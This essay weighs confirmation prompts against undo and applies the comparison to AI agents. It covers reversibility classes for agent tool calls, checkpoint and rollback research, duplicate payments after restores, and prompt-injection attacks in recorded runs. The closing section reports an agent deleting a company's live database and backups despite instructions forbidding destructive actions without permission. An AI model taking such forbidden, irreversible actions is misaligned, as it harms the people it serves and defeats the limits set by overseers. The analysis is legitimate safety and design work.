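Whether a prompt is worth its interruption depends on how often people err, how many errors the prompt catches, and how much each error costs. Let p be the share of actions that are errors, s the share of those errors that the prompt catches, L the loss from each error that goes through, and c the cost of showing one prompt. The prompt pays if

p × s × L > c

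Suppose that one action in 200 is an error, an error costs 20 dollars, and each prompt takes 2 cents' worth of the user's time. Without a prompt, errors cost an average of 10 cents per action (20 dollars / 200). The prompt is therefore worth showing only if it catches more than one error in five (2 cents / 10 cents).

Two cents is a low estimate of what a prompt costs. Farronato and colleagues value people's time at $36 an hour, the average American wage, or one cent a second. Their participants spent 7.34 seconds on a plain cookie banner. A prompt that took that long would cost 7.3 cents and have to catch 73% of errors to break even. The retyping design caught about that share in 2013, but retyping would probably take longer.

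The cost of a prompt falls as people get used to it, because they answer faster, but so does the share of errors it catches. The experiments by Bravo-Lillo and Busse measured both after twenty dialogs. The table treats the share who noticed the changed line as if it were the share of errors caught, and again assumes one error in 200 and a loss of 20 dollars:

| Design and study | Median time | Share who noticed | Cost per prompt | Loss prevented per prompt |
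|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 | 1.2 s | 21% | 1.2 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Plain, 2019 | 2.0 s | 15% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Swipe, 2014 | 3.9 s | 55% | 3.9 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Swipe, 2019 | 4.7 s | 37% | 4.7 cents | 3.7 cents |

Both designs are barely worthwhile with the 2014 figures, and neither is with the 2019 figures. The calculation is only illustrative, because noticing a changed line in a paid task is different from catching one's own error. But it shows that routine prompts for small losses have almost no value, even under fairly generous assumptions.

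If an error costs 200 dollars instead of 20, every prompt in the table prevents ten times as much loss and is easily worth the time it takes. The swipe design also becomes clearly better than the plain one, because the extra errors it catches would cost much more than the extra seconds are worth. In these examples, swiping becomes better than the plain dialog at a loss of about 16 dollars with the 2014 figures and about 25 dollars with the 2019 figures. This illustrates the principle of commensurate effort, that more effort is justified when more is at stake.

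The formula also shows that Microsoft's 98% guideline doesn't account for the size of the loss. If people err once in 200 actions, they should go ahead 99.5% of the time, so the guideline would remove the prompt even if a mistake would erase a disk. Microsoft avoids this result by separately recommending confirmations for risky actions that people can't easily undo.

However, the formula treats each prompt as independent. If habituation spreads between similar dialogs, every unnecessary prompt also reduces the share of errors that people catch at other prompts. A routine confirmation then does more harm than taking a few seconds to answer, and designers should consider this before adding another one, including an approval prompt for an AI agent.

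With undo, users do nothing extra for the 199 correct actions. They act only after an error, once they have seen the result and the error is easier to notice. Suppose people notice half of their errors in time and undo them at negligible cost. Undo then saves 5 cents per action. A prompt that costs 2 cents would have to catch 70% of errors to save as much.

This advantage disappears if nobody notices the error in time or the action is irreversible. Then even a prompt that catches one error in five may be the best protection available. Designers must also consider that people may act less carefully when they have undo.

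A program can sometimes prevent errors without a prompt or undo by showing people what they are acting on. Doctors occasionally enter an order, such as a prescription, in the wrong patient's record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that this happens with less than one order in 1,000, but up to two in 1,000 in emergency departments. At one in 1,000, a prompt that cost 2 cents and caught a fifth of these errors would save money only if each error cost more than 100 dollars. Giving a patient the wrong drug can easily cost more than that, but the prompt would still interrupt 999 correct orders to catch at most one wrong one.

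The researchers instead studied the effect of showing the patient's photograph at the top of the record. In 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, doctors and other staff made significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the photograph was there. The photograph took no extra time and gave staff nothing to dismiss. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar pattern in a children's hospital system. The odds that staff withdrew an order and entered it again, which the researchers used as a sign that the first order had been for the wrong patient, were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. Both studies were observational and did not assign photographs at random, so other differences between patients may explain part of the effect. The measure in the children's hospitals also misses wrong orders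 that nobody noticed.

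## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

To choose between undo and a confirmation prompt for an AI agent, a designer has to know which of the agent's actions can be undone. This is harder than for a text editor, where every command changes the same document. In one task, an agent may read a web page, edit a file, change a customer's record and email a supplier, and each action leaves its effects in a different place.

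### What the agent knows and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent knows about a task from what it has changed. The agent's knowledge is its context, the text the model reads before each step, which contains the conversation, the model's own reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Its changes are to the state of the outside world, such as files, bookings and sent messages.

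The software running an AI agent can always remove recent information from the agent's context by cutting it off at an earlier point. If the software deletes the last ten entries, the model continues as if they had never existed. A person who undoes a paragraph, by contrast, still remembers having written it. Cutting the context does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world, only some of which can be reversed.

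Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the outside world:

- Idempotent actions, as they use the word, change nothing. Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. The agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
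- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs far too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

They use these classes to work out what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent has looked up restaurants, drafted an invitation and emailed it, and the user then decides on an outdoor barbecue. The agent can abandon the search without loss and delete the draft. The email needs a correction, which causes some trouble whatever the agent does next. If the agent has also made a nonrefundable payment, it cannot fully satisfy the new request.

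Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". This follows directly from the definitions, so it depends on how accurately each action is classified. Once the agent has acted, a better model cannot reduce the harm from actions that are hard to undo. Better tools can, such as a booking service that allows cancellation, and so can leaving the irreversible steps until last. A more capable agent could also avoid some of the harm by checking with the user before it sends anything.

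The researchers tested ways of handling a change of mind on three simulated tasks, such as planning an event, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. The user's new instruction always contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. Under the researchers' own method, the agent returns to the point just before the earliest conflicting action, reverses or compensates what it has to, and continues from there. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over 144 runs of each method, with the amount of text processed measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write:

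| Response to the change of mind | Quality | Finished steps thrown away | Text processed (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 137 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 117 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting over and kept nearly all the finished work, but it didn't save processing. When the new instruction only added a requirement, continuing without undoing anything did just as well (3.63 against 3.60). The tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show how often a real hotel or airline would accept a cancellation.

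### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* uses a finer scale, intended for software that decides when an agent may act alone:

| Class | Name | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then tell the person |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
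| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect, as when the agent discloses information or destroys the only copy of data | Act only if a person explicitly authorises it |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. First, a full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, whoever the agent acts for already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

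Undo in a word processor normally meets all three conditions. The program has saved the deleted text, the writer may edit the document, and nobody else has read the bad version. An agent's action often meets some of the conditions but not others. For example, a log may record that a colleague had administrator rights until the agent removed them, but the agent may not have permission to grant them again.

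The same tool can belong to different classes depending on how the agent uses it, so the researchers' software also checks the details of each call. It classifies each call by its worst effect and puts calls it doesn't recognise into R4. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something, so the software may not treat the word alone as proof that the query is harmless.

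Saving a copy first can move an action into a less strict class. If a tool overwrites a private file, for example, a copy of the old version makes the action restorable. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, and if the copying fails, the call keeps its stricter class. Copying a file cannot move a payment or a disclosure into a less strict class.

An action's class doesn't show how much harm it can do. Sending a customer a thank-you note is irreversible but hardly matters, while a compensable action can still hurt people before anyone puts it right. The researchers therefore treat reversibility as a separate question from severity and permission. In the earlier formula for prompts, the class helps estimate what share of a loss would be permanent, but not how large the loss would be.

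### One task, call by call

Suppose a charity asks an agent to remove volunteers who have left. The agent reads the list of leavers, edits the rota on the office computer, deletes the leavers' rows from a database, revokes their access to a shared folder, and emails the charity's insurer about the change. Applying the rules of *Can You Undo It?* gives roughly this result:

| Call | Class | What the class depends on |
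|---|---|---|
| Read the list of leavers | R0 | The call only reads |
| Edit the rota | R1 | The software saved a copy of the file first, and nobody outside has used the new version |
| Delete rows from the database | R4, or R1 with a saved copy | The software saved the rows, the agent may write them back, and the deletion did not trigger anything else |
| Revoke access to the folder | R3 | Changes to access belong in R3 even if the agent could grant the access again |
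| Email the insurer | R4 | The insurer has received the information |

Zhai and colleagues list sending an email as compensable, but *Can You Undo It?* classifies deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. The right class depends on what was wrong with the email. If the agent gave the wrong date, a correction may repair nearly all the damage, but if it attached the volunteers' medical records, a second email can't undo the disclosure to the insurer. There is good reason to use the stricter class when software can't tell these cases apart.

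The agent's most damaging error could be in the call that looks safest, reading the list. If it reads last year's list, which includes people who have since returned, every later call runs as planned but removes the wrong people. The agent may not notice, because this is a mistake rather than a slip. The charity can restore the rota and the rows if copies exist, but it must still apologise to the volunteers and correct the email. The error would do much less harm if the agent waited to send the email until a person had reviewed the other changes.

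Reading private data can also make an agent's later calls riskier, because any call that can send information out might leak it. The researchers' software therefore raises such calls to R4 for the rest of the session, unless they go to an approved destination.

### What happened when the researchers tried to undo things

The researchers tested whether particular recovery methods restore the earlier state. Their test programs saved the copies and carried out the recovery, because the classification software does neither.

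In the file tests, an agent's edit changed a text file and, in some cases, a later edit by someone else followed. The table shows what happened with three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file:

| Later change | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier text came back | Earlier text came back | Earlier text came back |
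| To another paragraph | Later work lost | No change to the file | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| To the same line | Later work lost | No change to the file | No change to the file |

The cautious methods never lost anyone's work, but when they made no change, the agent's error stayed in the file for a person to fix.

Other tests used Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of saved steps called commits. The researchers' list put making a commit in R1 because a command called a soft reset can take the project back one commit. This worked in ordinary cases, but the list left out an exception. When the agent committed during an unfinished merge, in which Git combines two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way.

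Git also had the problem that writers have with undo in shared documents. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the end of the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. A version of the command that first checked whether the agent's commit was the latest made no change, so the colleague's commit stayed in the history.

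In a small database, the agent created a table and the researchers undid this by deleting the table. For a plain table, this restored the database's earlier contents. If the table numbered its rows automatically, the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. The leftover table is harmless, but it is why the researchers put the action in R2 instead of R1.

The result was worse when someone had added a row before the table was dropped. The row disappeared, and the database matched its original state exactly. This would have counted as a perfect undo in a test that only compared the database before and after. A test of recovery has to check both that the error is gone and that later work is still there.

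When the agent changed values in existing rows, the database made the change permanent before the tool reported back, so the database's usual cancel command could not undo it. The test program could write the old values back if it had saved them. It did this only in rows that still held the agent's value, so it never overwrote a later change.

Agents that use a web browser can also lose text by closing a tab. The researchers typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in an editor that allows formatting was lost in all three. If the page had stored every keystroke on the computer, the whole draft always came back. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browsers alone may not explain the differences. Still, the same "close tab" tool can lose a draft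 on one page and not on another, depending on how each page saves its text.

The researchers chose these tests to check particular claims, and most of the tests used two or four versions of the same small example. They show how recovery can fail but not how often it fails in real use.

### How many actions fall into each class

The researchers also classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. One of them, Shaad Sufi, later reviewed 150 of the labels and gave 148 ratings:

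| Class | Tools | Share of all tools | Labels the reviewer agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | 333 | 62% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 Restorable | 31 | 6% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 Compensable | 18 | 3% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 Hard to recover | 39 | 7% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 Irreversible | 115 | 21% | 30 of 34 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 were labeled irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. However, the researchers call these labels drafts and wrote them with AI help. An AI system also proposed most of Sufi's ratings, which he approved in batches, so his review is not an independent check.

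Even so, when Sufi disagreed with the list, he usually rated the tool as harder to reverse. He rated 67 tools as harder and six as easier, and he kept only one of the 31 restorable labels. Some of the differences came from his assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could repair it. If he is right, even fewer tools are restorable than the list suggests. The counts also don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and an agent may edit a file a thousand times for each message it sends.

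Toolmakers can use MCP hints to describe their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. The researchers translated these hints into classes and compared them with their own list for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools. The hints cannot mark an action as compensable, so the translation never produced class R2. For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the list would change whether the software asks a person for approval. For 20 of these, the software would not ask for approval even though the list requires it.

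The researchers then applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 earlier test runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They counted how often software that asks for approval before any action in R2 or above would have stopped the agent. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have done so 1,904 times, which is about 1.6 times per run, or before 22% of the agent's calls.

Under a much simpler rule, asking before every call that changes something, the agent would have stopped 1,895 times, so the five classes did not reduce the number of prompts. The two rules produced the same number of prompts in every one of the 1,112 ordinary runs on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent's changes there were apparently never restorable in the strict sense. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a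 prompt.

The classes did make a difference in the other 949 runs, where someone had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent read. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular call. Their software would have required approval for all 29 calls, and the simpler rule for 18. The software caught the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a way of leaking data.

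All the recordings came from one model, and the researchers had to use their judgment to sort the recorded tools into their own classes. The counts also cover only where the software would have paused, not what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Making up for effects that cannot be reversed

A system often has to combine restoration, which brings back the exact earlier state, with compensation. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that does both. It was designed to help the people who run such servers, whose errors caused an estimated 20% to 50% of system outages at the time.

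Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter, and the mail server loses good messages for a day before anyone notices. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the bad filter, but it would also lose the messages users have received since and undo their filing and deleting. Brown and Patterson's system instead rewinds the whole server to a saved state from before the error, lets the administrator repair the filter, and then replays every delivery and user action since then on the repaired server.

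Replay works because the system records what each user intended, not what the faulty server did. When someone deletes a message, the system records that the user wanted to delete it and identifies the message by a permanent name that remains valid after the repair. This approach removes the error and keeps the later work across a whole server, as a three-way merge does for a file.

A repair causes difficulty when it changes what people have already seen. If the repaired filter now blocks a message that someone read yesterday, the message vanishes from their inbox without warning. Brown and Patterson's system therefore looks for differences only in things that users had already seen, since unseen differences are the benefits of the repair. When it finds one, it compensates, usually by leaving an apology and an explanation of the change in the inbox. If a folder that a user needs no longer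 exists, the system recreates it inside a folder called Lost&Found.

The system also handles decisions that people based on information that later changed. If a user deleted a message after reading a version that the faulty server had garbled, the replay cancels the deletion, tells the user, and lets them decide again. Brown and Patterson expected people to accept these surprises if the system explained them well, because people already accepted filters that replace an infected message with a notice, but they didn't test this with users.

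One email system delays the final outcome of some errors to leave time for fixing them. If the server can't deliver a message, it immediately sends the sender a provisional notice that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying. It sends the final rejection only after about four hours, and an administrator who fixes a wrong setting before then can still have the message delivered. After the final rejection, the system won't deliver the message even if it could, because the sender may already have phoned the recipient or written to someone else.

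Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply compensation to AI agents. They borrow the saga, a method from 1987 for long database jobs, which pairs each step with another that makes up for it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for all the completed steps in reverse order. One of their examples is a trip from San Francisco to Germany with five bookings:

1. A flight to Berlin
2. A hotel in Berlin
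3. A train to Cologne
4. A hotel in Cologne
5. A flight home

If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight, and plans the trip again. To do this, it must have saved the confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines, and the dependencies between bookings. Chang and Geng store this information outside the agent's context because models lose track of details in long tasks. In one of their tests, a flight was delayed while a family was planning a Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7 then had the host leave the house while the turkey was in the oven, although the task required someone to stay home.

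Chang and Geng describe compensation as a return to the original state, but the travellers may have paid cancellation fees, and the cheap fare may be gone when they rebook. The option to compensate can also expire. A booking that the agent could cancel for free on Monday may be non-refundable on Tuesday, so an action can move from R2 to R4 without anyone doing anything. Chang and Geng evaluated their system only on planning problems such as the dinner, so they didn't test whether an agent can cancel real bookings reliably.

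### Why a restored agent may pay twice

The software that runs agents often saves checkpoints so that a task can continue after a crash or a person can return to an earlier point. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, so the agent may repeat an action it no longer has a record of.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. Then the agent crashes while confirming the receipt, and the software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent reads the request, makes up a new reference number and sends another 500 dollars.

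Banks and payment services have a protection against paying twice. If a program gets no confirmation that its request arrived, it sends the request again with the same reference, and the service pays only once. This works only if the program repeats its request exactly, as ordinary software does. A language model writes the request afresh each time, and small numerical differences in the hardware can change its wording even at settings meant to make its output predictable. If the reference changes, the service treats the second request as a separate order, and the bank's records show two valid transfers.

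Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. The test was small and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so it shows how duplication happens but not how common it is. The researchers also found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls or emails, in the user communities of 12 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents.

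Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, measured what five such frameworks do after an interruption, mostly without using a language model at all. Even when the program's requests were entirely predictable, completed actions could run again:

- CrewAI's documentation promises that a restored run will not repeat completed work, but it repeated completed steps that had outside effects.
- LangGraph did not repeat finished work when it resumed after a pause for approval, but it did after the operating system had forcibly stopped the program.
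- LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the part of a step that comes before a pause. Its documentation tells developers to make that part safe to run again.

A developer who moves a payment agent from one framework to another could introduce duplicate payments without changing the payment code.

Khan also found that when a person returned to a saved approval point in LangGraph and gave a different answer, the framework stored the new answer but never used it. In another test, several copies of a program resumed from the same saved approval at the same time, and nearly all of them carried out the approved action, so approving one payment could result in several. Khan wrote an add-on that lets only one copy proceed.

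To prevent double payments, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. If the restored agent tried to make the same payment again, the software would return the recorded result without contacting the bank. A second model would judge whether the two requests are the same, since their wording may differ. The researchers have not built this, and the second model could make errors. A simpler safeguard for payments might be to have the software choose the reference number and save it before the checkpoint, so that the restored agent would send the same number again.

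### What coding agents' checkpoints restore

Programmers who use coding agents can restore checkpoints by hand. The makers' documentation shows that products which use the same word save different things:

| Product | What a restore brings back | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with the agent's editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by helper agents, most edits made outside the session, linked files |
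| Cursor | Files the agent changed | The conversation and the user's manual edits |
| Gemini CLI, "restore" command | All project files and the conversation | Anything outside the project |
| Gemini CLI, "rewind" command | Files changed with the agent's editing tools, the conversation, or both | The user's manual edits and changes made by shell commands |

Agents often use shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can move, overwrite or delete files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves files at each of the user's prompts but doesn't track what shell commands do to them. The user can restore a file that the agent overwrote with its editing tools, but generally not one that it overwrote or deleted with a shell command. The exception, according to Anthropic's guide for developers, is a file that the editing tools had already changed in the main conversation.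 Claude Code keeps saved files for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Cursor also makes checkpoints automatically. It advises people to use them only to undo the agent's changes, and according to an earlier version of its documentation, they do not track manual edits. In Gemini CLI, the restore command works only if the user has switched on a feature that is off by default. When that feature is on, the program saves the whole project in a hidden Git store before the agent changes a file, according to Google's *Checkpointing*.

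Saving the whole project covers more kinds of change, but restoring it can destroy later work. GitHub warns users of its Copilot command-line agent that rewinding reverts their manual edits and the effects of shell commands along with the agent's changes. Rewinding also deletes every file created since the snapshot. Claude Code tracks only some changes, so it can undo fewer errors but is less likely to erase what the user has typed. The file tests in *Can You Undo It?* suggest that a three-way merge would often avoid having to choose between undoing more errors and keeping the user's work, but none of these makers describes its restore command as merging.

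A restore can also leave the agent's conversation inconsistent with the files. After a restore in Cursor, the conversation still contains the agent's description of edits that no longer exist. Google warns that users who revert only the files may need to tell the model they did so. Claude Code users can instead return to an earlier point in the conversation and keep the current files. This helps when the code is good but the discussion has gone wrong, although the agent then has no record of why it wrote the code that way.

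When a user restores a checkpoint in Gemini CLI, the program offers the original tool call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. An agent that crashed during a payment would be safer if it also waited for the user before retrying, as long as the user could see that the first payment had gone through.

These checkpoints cover only files and conversations. Restoring one won't undo an agent's other actions, such as publishing code on a shared server, changing a live database or posting a message. Anthropic and Cursor advise users to keep permanent history in Git, which can restore an old version of a file but can't unsend a message either.

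## What happens when agents and their operators count on undo?

Programmers usually restore a coding agent's checkpoints by hand, but researchers have built software that lets an agent ask to return to an earlier state. In simulated tasks, agents with such a tool succeed more often. In real use, operators have found that the recovery they expected did not work, or that they could restore data they had been told was lost.

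### An agent that can ask to go back

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which software saves a checkpoint of the simulated world's state and the agent's conversation before each of the agent's actions. The agent has a Rollback tool with a single field, where it writes why it wants to abandon its current attempt.

When the agent calls this tool, a reviewer reads the record and decides whether to go back. The reviewer is the same language model with different instructions. It also checks the agent's work every four to eight steps without being asked, because an agent may not notice that it is stuck.

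If the reviewer decides to go back, the model picks out the stretch of steps that probably contains the error and chooses the latest checkpoint in it from which the agent can avoid the problem. The software restores the world and the conversation to that point but keeps a short memory of the goal, facts about the world, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation because a note that the agent is holding a bottle, for example, would be false once the software had put the bottle back.

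In one test, the agent had to put a soap bottle in a toilet. It searched three cabinets, found a spray bottle and put that on the toilet instead. It noticed the error and asked to go back. The software returned it to a point before it had taken the spray bottle, but the memory still listed what was in the cabinets. The agent then searched a countertop, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

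The researchers used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. ALFWorld contains household tasks like this one, and ScienceWorld contains simple science experiments, both in simulated worlds described in text. GAIA contains questions that require web searches, code and files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three benchmarks, with three language models as the agent:

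| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 39.2 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| Start again after a failure, with a written lesson | 43.9 | 58.1 | 73.5 |
| An earlier rollback method | 41.0 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| Rollback with a lasting memory | 47.0 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

The new method solved 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than an agent with no recovery method. The earlier rollback method did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, so being able to go back does not help by itself. On ScienceWorld, the earlier method went back about three times per task and the new method about once.

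The gains also varied by type of task and were smallest on GAIA, at 1 to 4 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to a 24-step limit, which left little room to try again. Another likely reason is that much of the work in GAIA is reading, which leaves little to undo. In one GAIA example, the agent tried several programs that could not open an old spreadsheet. These attempts changed nothing, and the researchers say an agent could probably have succeeded by switching to another approach without going back.

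Yu and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on ScienceWorld. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent solved 67.9% of the tasks without any recovery method, 70.5% with the memory alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The pattern was similar with Qwen3.8-27B, but the differences were small with the weakest model. Research on error management training suggests that people learn from working out what went wrong. These results suggest that agents also benefit more from undo if they keep what they learned from the mistake.

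When the reviewer checked only if the agent asked, success fell from 76.8% to 73.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 79.7% to 73.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. As with pilots and power plant crews, some mistakes are caught only when someone else checks, although here the reviewer was another copy of the same model.

The memory can also preserve a false lesson. In one failed task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and since it could hold only one thing, every later attempt to take the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer misread this, and the memory recorded that the agent could not pick up the cloth. The software went back nine times, six of them to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. One time it went back far enough that the agent's hand was empty, but the agent took the towel again. The agent used up its 100 steps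 without finishing.

### Undo in two small games

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) tests rollback in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The tests used two simple games and no language model. In the first game, the program walks across a grid beside a cliff. It loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. In the second, it drives a taxi on a small grid and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

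The program estimates how good each move will be. If a move turns out much worse than estimated, the software puts the program back where it was. The table shows averages over 100,000 games of each kind:

| Average per game | Ordinary learning | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff: falls | 2.2 | 0.004 |
| Cliff: steps | 181 | 183 |
| Cliff: score | −400 | −180 |
| Cliff: rollbacks | none | 3.4 |
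| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: steps | 682 | 699 |
| Taxi: score | −1,653 | −567 |
| Taxi: rollbacks | none | 111.5 |

Rollback removed more than 99% of the falls and illegal actions, but the programs did not finish sooner. In the cliff game, avoiding 2.2 falls at 100 points each saves 220 points, which is the whole improvement. In the taxi game, avoiding 110 illegal actions at 10 points each saves about 1,100 points, and the score improved by 1,086. The higher scores therefore seem to come almost entirely from penalties that the software cancelled.

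The number of rollbacks in the taxi game was also almost the same as the number of illegal actions without rollback. The program apparently kept trying illegal actions about as often, and the software undid them. This is a good result if undo always works, but if it stopped working, the program would probably make about as many errors as one that had never had it.

Sorstkins and colleagues also added a penalty for moves that are hard to reverse, but it did not help. Rollback alone scored slightly better than the complete method in both games, and the penalty alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning.

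### Why benchmarks flatter undo

In these tests, the software controls the agent's whole environment and can restore all of it. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it can restart the task and repeat the agent's actions up to the chosen point. For GAIA, it restores the files in the agent's workspace. Nobody else changes anything in the meantime, so restoring an earlier state erases no one else's work, and no outsider has seen the agent's errors. The tests therefore meet the conditions for exact restoration by design. Both papers acknowledge that real systems may not allow it.

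The scores also leave out harm along the way. An agent that spills something, goes back and then succeeds gets full marks. That is fair in a simulation, where going back removes the spill, but an agent that sent a customer the wrong bill before sending the right one would not deserve the same score.

Some recovery tools do address actions with outside effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that logs an agent's actions so that it can compensate for them when something fails. On complex problems, it used 1.5 to 8 times less time and text than methods in which a language model works out the recovery. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system in which a separate undo agent lists executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

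These tools still need a working compensating action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems from that year and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. For example, an agent that gets no reply to a payment request must check with the payment service what happened before it tries again, or it may pay twice. The same paper cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which rolling back also led to a skipped malware check and unauthorized mail forwarding.

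There is also little evidence on how well recovery works in real systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery. It recommends measures that database engineers already use, such as how often restores succeed, how long they take and how much recent data they lose. A company could start measuring these by restoring copies of its data to a spare machine.

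### Do agents take more risks when they can go back?

People plan less when they can undo, and language models might do something similar. An agent that knows about a rollback tool might delete a folder without checking what is in it. The tool might instead make the agent more careful by reminding it that its actions have consequences. No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents take more risks when told they can undo their actions.

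The rollback benchmarks cannot answer this question because Yu and colleagues counted successes, steps and rollbacks, but not damaging actions. They also told agents with the Rollback tool that going back is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory" and did not mention the tool to agents without it, so the results cannot separate the effect of knowing about the tool from the effect of having it.

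To test this directly, researchers could give agents the same tasks and tools and vary only one sentence of their instructions. One group would be told that the operator can restore any file, another that nothing can be restored, and a third would be told nothing about recovery. The researchers would count how often each group deleted or overwrote things without checking first. Some tasks should include actions that the promised recovery does not cover, such as sending a message. If the 1996 argument about undo is right, the harm will come from these actions, where agents wrongly rely on undo.

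Developers may also become less careful. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that easy recovery could tempt them to weaken the checks an agent performs before acting. Suppose an agent acts alone only when it is at least 95% sure of what the user wants, and otherwise asks. Users get tired of the questions. If the software can reverse most errors automatically, the developer can lower the threshold to 80% and please users, while someone else is harmed by the additional errors. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because others bear the consequences.

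Bhatia and Neuman say that nobody has measured this effect in agent systems, and that researchers still debate whether safety equipment has the same effect on drivers. They propose that every automatic reversal should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it. Aviation safety programs similarly record near misses. The reputation records would show developers how many errors their recovery system was hiding, which would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong.

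### A database and its backups

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. A different company makes Cursor, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates it.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The agent later wrote that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and should have asked first. The deletion is not in dispute, but a model's later explanation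 is not a reliable record of why it acted.

PocketOS founder Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call had deleted the company's database and all the volume-level backups, which people would naturally expect to survive the loss of the original. He also said that bookings from the last three months were gone, which suggests that the newest copy he could find was about three months old.

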